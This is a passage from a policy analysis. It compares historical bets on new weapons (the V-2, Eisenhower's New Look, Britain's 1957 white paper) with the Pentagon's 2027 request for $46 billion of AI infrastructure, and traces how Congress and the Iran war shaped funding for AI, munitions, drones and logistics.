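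Meanwhile Britain kept needing ordinary soldiers. They went to Kuwait in 1961 to deter an Iraqi invasion, and from 1963 to 1966 they fought Indonesian forces in Borneo, where nuclear weapons were of no use. But the smaller volunteer army managed there, which supports Sandys's view that Britain could do without conscripts.

### What made the difference

| | V-2 | New Look | British white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
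| Was the new weapon ready? | One good flight before approval of production | Bombs and bombers already in service | Bombers in service, but the missile never arrived |
| How did others respond? | The Allies diverted few forces | The Soviet Union built its own bombs and missiles | The United States became the supplier |
| Could it do the old forces' work? | It bombed cities worse than aircraft did | It could deter a major war but was little use in a small one | The same as in the American case |

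Eisenhower had the advantage of relying on weapons that already worked. Sandys cut fighters and soldiers immediately, counting on a missile that Britain never put into service. At the 10% yearly chance of war used earlier, a state that waits four years between giving up the old capability and getting the new one has about a one in three chance of having to fight without either. Britain had its bombers to cover that period.

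The Soviet response weakened the New Look but did not make it worthless. Soviet scientists tested their first thermonuclear device in August 1953, two months before Eisenhower's officials adopted the policy. Once the Soviet Union could reach American cities, the American nuclear threat lost much of its force, as Ridgway had warned. But Nikita Khrushchev also chose to rely more on missiles and cut the Soviet armed forces by about two million people between 1955 and 1960, so the United States faced more warheads but a smaller army.

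The allocation rule from the previous section depends on how easily a new weapon can replace old forces, and this varies with the kind of war. Nuclear weapons could replace many soldiers in deterring an invasion of Western Europe but hardly any in Borneo. The V-2 could replace bombers, but it cost much more for each ton of explosive delivered. A single average across all possible wars would have hidden the shortage of ordinary troops that worried Ridgway and Taylor.

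### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of these mistakes could happen again with AI. The people who run a programme usually know most about it and gain most from its growth, as Dornberger did, so a government should be careful about taking their word for a rival's progress. Eisenhower's Treasury liked the bomb because it seemed able to replace people who had to be paid every year, and a finance ministry may like AI for the same reason. But AI would save money only on work it can do, and not on work such as that of mechanics in repair depots, who would still be needed.

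Britain's experience is most relevant to American allies. A country that cut its own forces and relied on American chips and models would be exposed to decisions made in Washington, as Macmillan was when the United States cancelled the Skybolt missile. He got Polaris instead because Kennedy wanted to help him. An ally could protect itself by keeping enough conventional forces to manage for several years without the AI system.

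The comparison is much weaker on funding. Large rockets had no private market in the 1930s. Dornberger (1963) recalled that the inventors had imagination and skill but no rich sponsor, and no idea how much development would cost. As late as 1941 Hermann Oberth, a leading rocket theorist who knew nothing of the army's work, asked for $10,000 to develop a missile with a range of 200 miles. Only a state would pay the actual cost of development. Private companies, by contrast, already spend far more on compute than any government does, so a state that wants compute can often rent it without first taking money from its army.

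Compute also keeps some value if the military plan fails, whereas Germany could not have sold its V-2s to anyone. If a government bought $10 billion of chips that last five years and gave up after two, the chips should still be worth roughly $3.5 billion to a private buyer, assuming new chips had become 30% more cost-effective each year. The government would get less if it sold a huge number of chips at once, or if it gave up because demand for AI had collapsed everywhere.

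AI's military value is also harder to judge in advance. Anyone could multiply the number of V-2s by the size of the warhead and see how little explosive they would deliver, and by 1953 the world knew what nuclear weapons did to a city. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model that does not exist yet. Its effect might range from faster paperwork to the loss of an enemy's entire command network. The failure of the V-2 and the success of nuclear deterrence are therefore equally poor evidence of whether AI will disappoint or be decisive.

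That uncertainty affects how much a government should cut and how soon. Eisenhower could reduce the Army with some confidence because he knew what he had in its place, and his successor could rebuild it in a few years. A government that closed a shipyard or a missile factory to pay for AI would lose something that takes much longer to replace, before it knew whether AI could do the same work.

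## The Pentagon's 2027 request: AI data centres beside missiles, ships and supply

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build and run its own AI infrastructure. It put the request in the same bill as missiles, ships and supply for drones, in a year when the United States was at war with Iran. By early December Congress had approved none of the AI money.

### What the Pentagon asked for

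The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It planned to get $1.1 trillion through the annual spending bills and $350 billion through a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Press reports often give the total as $1.5 trillion because they include about $50 billion for defence work elsewhere in the government. Most of the $50 billion is for the Energy Department, which makes nuclear warheads and would get $41 billion under the plan the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed.

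The $350 billion alone is a little over 1% of GDP. The breakdown below comes from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Part of the $350 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Industrial base, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals | $113.1 billion |
| Drones and defences against them, including $13.5 billion for "contested logistics" | $53.6 billion |
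| Munitions | $47.0 billion |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Housing, other facilities and school vouchers | $36.0 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion |
| Aircraft | $14.4 billion |
| Space | $11.7 billion |
| Ships, including $130 million for one used sealift ship | $7.7 billion |
| Other AI projects | $2.9 billion |

AI infrastructure would get almost as much as munitions and six times as much as ships. The used sealift ship, which would carry troops' equipment and supplies overseas, would cost less than half as much as the five fireboats in the same part of the request.

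Cutting the data centres would not necessarily have given the armed forces many more missiles. The Pentagon priced THAAD interceptors at about $12.8 million each, so $46 billion would buy roughly 3,600. Making that many would take nine years, even at the 400 a year the manufacturer hopes to reach. The request already included money for 830 interceptors, about two years' output at that rate. Used ships are easier to get quickly, and 1% of the AI money would have paid for three more.

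Some of the request cannot be classed simply as AI or weapons spending. The industrial-base money includes about $30 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, some of it for advanced chip packaging. Another $20 billion would cover expected losses on loans to strategic companies, supporting part of the $200 billion in lending that Congress authorised in 2025. A new $1 billion investment fund could invest in AI hardware, mines and logistics.

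### One AI programme, three published prices

News reports have given very different figures for the AI programme because the Pentagon spread it over three budget lines.

| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
| Equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion |
| Operations, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
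| Total | $46.0 billion |

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers the $29.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls the AI Arsenal initiative. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* treats the $4.2 billion as the entire programme. Neither article counts the $12.3 billion for operations at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks.

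The full $46 billion is about 0.14% of GDP, or 0.15% of the smaller GDP of 2025. By Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about three times that share at their peaks. The sum is close to the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, and about a sixth of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's national project.

Most of the money would go on data centres and the chips to fill them. DefenseScoop quotes budget documents describing "hardened" buildings at several sites, which would house AI supercomputers and be secure enough for classified work. The Pentagon also wants regional centres in the United States and abroad, some beside its combatant commands, and small data centres in containers that troops could take with them. The Pentagon says shared, government-owned equipment would cost less than the scattered clusters of chips its offices now buy separately. Other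 federal agencies could use the new infrastructure, so not all of the $46 billion is strictly military.

At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion a gigawatt, the $33.7 billion for equipment would buy about 0.8 GW, less than half the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Hardened buildings would probably cost more than ordinary ones. The $12.3 billion for operations could cover staff, electricity and rented compute, but the Pentagon's published list does not break it down.

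The Pentagon has not said how much it would spend on training. It wants the regional centres to support "a strategic training core", which could mean training new models from scratch or only adapting existing ones to classified data. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, it would spend about $23 billion on research of all kinds, including perhaps $2.3 billion on final training runs. The real amount may well be lower, because the Pentagon is mainly trying to bring commercial models into its operations, and their developers have already paid to train them. The request is therefore only weak evidence that a government wants to pay for frontier training, though it is good evidence of demand for a lot of compute.

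### Logistics in the regular budget

About $18 billion of the $350 billion is clearly for logistics, excluding ammunition and minerals. Of that, $13.5 billion is for contested logistics, which would supply drones in places under enemy attack. The Pentagon would lease sites, buy thousands of container platforms and move them by commercial transport to keep military ships and aircraft free. Another $3 billion would pay for spare parts and repairs for the F-35 fighter. The Defense Logistics Agency would get $0.9 billion to keep forces overseas supplied until factories reached wartime production. The rest is for the used sealift ship and for fleet oilers, which refuel warships at sea.

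The armed forces pay for most of their fuel, repairs and supplies through the regular budget. This makes it misleading to compare the AI and logistics requests in this count, where the Pentagon asked for two and a half times as much for AI.

That budget has no single line for logistics, but Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* gives a rough idea of the amount. Their bill would provide $1,073 billion, including $203 billion for pay and benefits, $286 billion for buying weapons and $203 billion for research. The remaining $380 billion or so is mostly for operating and maintaining the forces, though it also covers things like health care and the upkeep of bases. If only a quarter of that went on fuel, transport, supply and repair, logistics would get $95 billion a year, about twice the AI request.

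The bill includes $390 million for three used sealift ships and $1.7 billion to cover an expected shortfall in fuel funding. The committee also says it would fully fund the services' equipment maintenance accounts, although the maintenance backlog has been growing. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill would give $4.8 billion to the revolving funds, which buy fuel and parts in bulk and sell them to the services. That is $2.6 billion more than in 2026 but $2.7 billion less than the Pentagon requested.

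Most of the regular money maintains existing forces, whereas the AI money would be new. Under the allocation rule, additional money matters more than the total, and the Pentagon asked for far more additional money for AI than for supply. But the government already spends perhaps $95 billion a year on logistics, so it has not abandoned logistics for compute.

### The risk of using a reconciliation bill

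The AI programme depended entirely on the reconciliation bill. Defence Blog found that the $4.2 billion equipment line had no regular funding in the 2027 request and no funding at all in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon put the other two parts of the $46 billion in the same bill, so it would have no smaller version of the programme to fall back on if the bill failed.

Funding through reconciliation has advantages. A party that controls both chambers can pass the bill without the other party's votes, and the money comes on top of the regular defence budget, so the armed services don't have to give up programmes. The administration also asked for a 10% cut in other discretionary spending, but that would have covered only a small part of the increase.

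The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects strongly to funding lasting needs with one-time reconciliation money. Stopgap laws, which Congress usually passes when it misses its budget deadline, do not extend programmes funded this way. The Pentagon has also been slow to use the money, having committed only half of its share to contracts and other purposes almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law.

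The committee especially criticised the Pentagon for requesting $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multi-year missile contracts, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms". Data centres have a similar problem. Replacing worn-out equipment and paying for electricity at a 0.8 GW site would cost nearly $6 billion a year at the prices used earlier, and a future Congress would have to provide that money.

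The 2025 reconciliation law had already caused similar trouble. It gave the Pentagon $156 billion, but the Pentagon then identified $26.6 billion of shortfalls because its 2026 request did not match the law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee has a stake in this argument, since reconciliation weakens its control over yearly spending. Even so, its figures show why a company might hesitate to build a factory or a data centre with one-time money.

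Officials put most of their new missile money in the same uncertain bill as AI while the war was using up missiles, so AI's place there does not prove that they thought it unimportant. They may have expected popular items to attract votes for the whole package.

### What Congress did with it

Republican senators began to doubt the plan well before the midterm elections. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that on 9 June Mitch McConnell, who leads the Senate's work on defence spending, and Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, both said the bill was unlikely to pass. By 12 June, news outlets had reported President Trump's call for Republicans to pass it "IMMEDIATELY".

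The House Appropriations Committee went ahead with a regular bill and approved it by 34 votes to 27, according to E&E News' *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. The committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) puts the bill at $1.072 trillion, slightly below the Pentagon's regular request because another bill pays for military construction. The bill leaves out the $17.1 billion for Golden Dome that the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation.

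In July House Republicans proposed a reconciliation package with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what the White House wanted. AI infrastructure would have received about $8 billion if the money had been divided in the same proportions as the original request. The House adopted the budget resolution, the first step towards such a package, by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on one before the midterms (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, 2026). Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reported that by August three of the four congressional committees that handle defence had released bills, and none took up the $350 billion.

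The Democrats then won both chambers. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) judged that a reconciliation bill was probably off the table, and reported that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap on defence. The administration still had until January to pass the bill with Republican votes. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for "$350 billion at a minimum". But some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

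On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own regular bill, into which it had moved nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's reconciliation request. The table shows roughly which parts of the request the committee kept. The AI figure is an upper limit, because the other rows account for about $60 billion of the $69 billion.

| | Requested through reconciliation | Moved into the Senate's regular bill |
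|---|---|---|
| Munitions | $47.0 billion | about $42 billion |
| Golden Dome | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| F-35 fighter | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | at most about $9 billion |

These figures are approximate because the committee and the Pentagon group their spending differently. Still, the committee clearly protected munitions and left most of the AI request, possibly all of it, to a bill that looked unlikely to pass. The committee also warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" Golden Dome, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

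The committee added about $92 billion for its priorities but kept its total almost exactly equal to the Pentagon's regular request, so it must have cut a similar amount from other lines. Some of the money came from shipbuilding. The committee would pay for several ships in instalments, including a Columbia-class submarine and two Virginia-class submarines, and said this would free money in 2027 for missiles and other priorities. The Navy would still get the ships if later Congresses paid the remaining instalments. In this bill, the pressure on the shipbuilding budget came from missiles and had little to do with AI data centres.

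Three days later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports him as saying that any smaller version would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Such a bill would put war costs ahead of data centres. By early December Congress had passed no reconciliation bill and had not finished the regular defence bill.

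### How the Iran war squeezed the operating accounts

The war with Iran began on 28 February, in the middle of a fiscal year whose budget had no money for it. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller put the cost at $29 billion and acknowledged the figure was incomplete. CSIS later estimated the extra cost at $34 billion to $42 billion, which is less than the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure.

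The armed forces had to pay for the first months of the war from their existing operating accounts. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said the service was already cutting exercises, flying hours and instruction for recruits. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that commands buy most of their AI software with money from the same accounts, so a headquarters might have to choose between a software subscription and fuel for an exercise. This is the most direct competition between AI and logistics in the 2026 budget, but the war caused the shortage, which hurt AI along with training and maintenance.

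In early June President Trump issued two directives telling the government, and its national security agencies in particular, to adopt AI faster. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, $67.1 billion of it for defence.

| Emergency request for defence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing munitions | $21 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.3 billion |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | $5.1 billion |
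| Other defence needs | $23.7 billion |

Lackey objects that the request had no dedicated line for the AI software that the two directives called for. He acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the armed forces, so he stands to gain from such a line. He also accepts that it is fair to ask whether the line was necessary. Commanders could still buy software from their operating accounts if Congress refilled them, and an emergency wartime request is mainly meant to cover the war. Still, officials who had just called for rapid adoption of AI asked for four times as much for munitions as for cybersecurity and autonomy combined.

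Pentagon officials said the emergency request could include some of the same weapons as the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Adding the two together could therefore count those weapons twice. In mid-November the two parties were still heading for a fight over money for the war, Rainey reported.

The shortage is also a problem for the data centre plan, because a command can't make much use of a new data centre without software, trained staff and good data. The operating accounts fund much of that. If those accounts are empty, the Pentagon could own a great deal of compute that its commanders can't afford to use. In the CES function from the comparison of compute and logistics, this would be a case of low *s*, where more of one input adds little without the other.

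### Giving up traditional weapons for drones

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 12 June that the Pentagon might sacrifice older kinds of weapon for newer technology. If the reconciliation bill failed, he said, it would "make other trade-offs", and he asked how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to give up for cheap autonomous ones. Exquisite weapons are very capable but expensive and slow to build. Freedberg (2026) reported the remarks in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

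Michael compared choosing between drones and expensive weapons to balancing any budget. He said nothing about cutting fuel, spare parts or sealift to pay for data centres. Drones are themselves conventional weapons that need factories and supply lines. A quarter of the Pentagon's drone request was for logistics, so cutting the drone programme would probably cut its supply network too.

The Senate committee chose almost the opposite of what Michael suggested. It kept most of the money for advanced missiles and part of that for F-35s, and would give the Pentagon's new drone organisation an extra $3 billion of the $53.6 billion requested for it. Michael had acknowledged that "Congress does appropriations" and that the Pentagon does the best it can with what it receives.

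The committee had some practical reasons for its choice. Missile makers already had designs, production lines and outline agreements with the Pentagon, and the war had just shown how quickly stocks could run down. The Pentagon was requesting very large sums for drone and AI programmes that had produced much less with earlier funding. A senator who believed AI would matter enormously could still think missiles were the safer purchase for 2027.

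### How urgent was the AI programme?

The size of the request and the change of names in the autumn both suggest urgency inside the administration. During a war, officials asked for almost as much for AI infrastructure as for munitions, for a programme that had no earlier budget of its own. After Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, called this "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going".

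Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that in November the Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, its main AI software for commanders. An anonymous source told her that the previous director had left and that several other senior jobs were empty. By contrast, everyone who dealt with the Manhattan Project knew that General Groves was in charge.

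Congress showed much less urgency. Trump's party controlled both chambers from April to December and did not pass the bill, so Democratic opposition can't explain the failure. The programme had reached the fourth of the five steps that usually turn a scare into spending. It had a rival, a plan and agencies to carry it out, but it lacked the votes. Truman's rearmament plans were in a similar position in the spring of 1950, before North Korea invaded the South. The war with Iran was also a shock, but it made missiles look scarce rather than compute.

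The Army is trying to attract data centres without waiting for Congress. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that in November the Army offered to lease land at nine bases, including Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and Tooele Army Depot in Utah, to private developers. The Army will consider only proposals that include power generation as well as a data centre. This could bring more compute and electricity to the bases at little public cost. But the data centres would be commercial, so the Army would have to negotiate for priority in using them.

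One country's decisions in one year don't show how governments in general would choose. The United States already has several companies that each spend more on compute than the Pentagon requested, which makes a public programme less necessary. A state without such companies might put AI first. The war also made the case for missiles unusually strong in 2026. In a peaceful year with full stocks, or after a rival had unveiled a frightening AI system, the same committee might have protected funding for the data centres and left funding for some of the missiles uncertain. Some AI spending is also secret, and the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", for example, has no public details.

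The request was also an easy test of the administration's priorities. The AI money would have come on top of all other spending, so officials did not have to say which ships or repair depots they would give up for it. If the new Congress holds defence to about $1 trillion and the Pentagon still wants its data centres, it will have to fund them from the regular budget, which also pays for fuel and spare parts.
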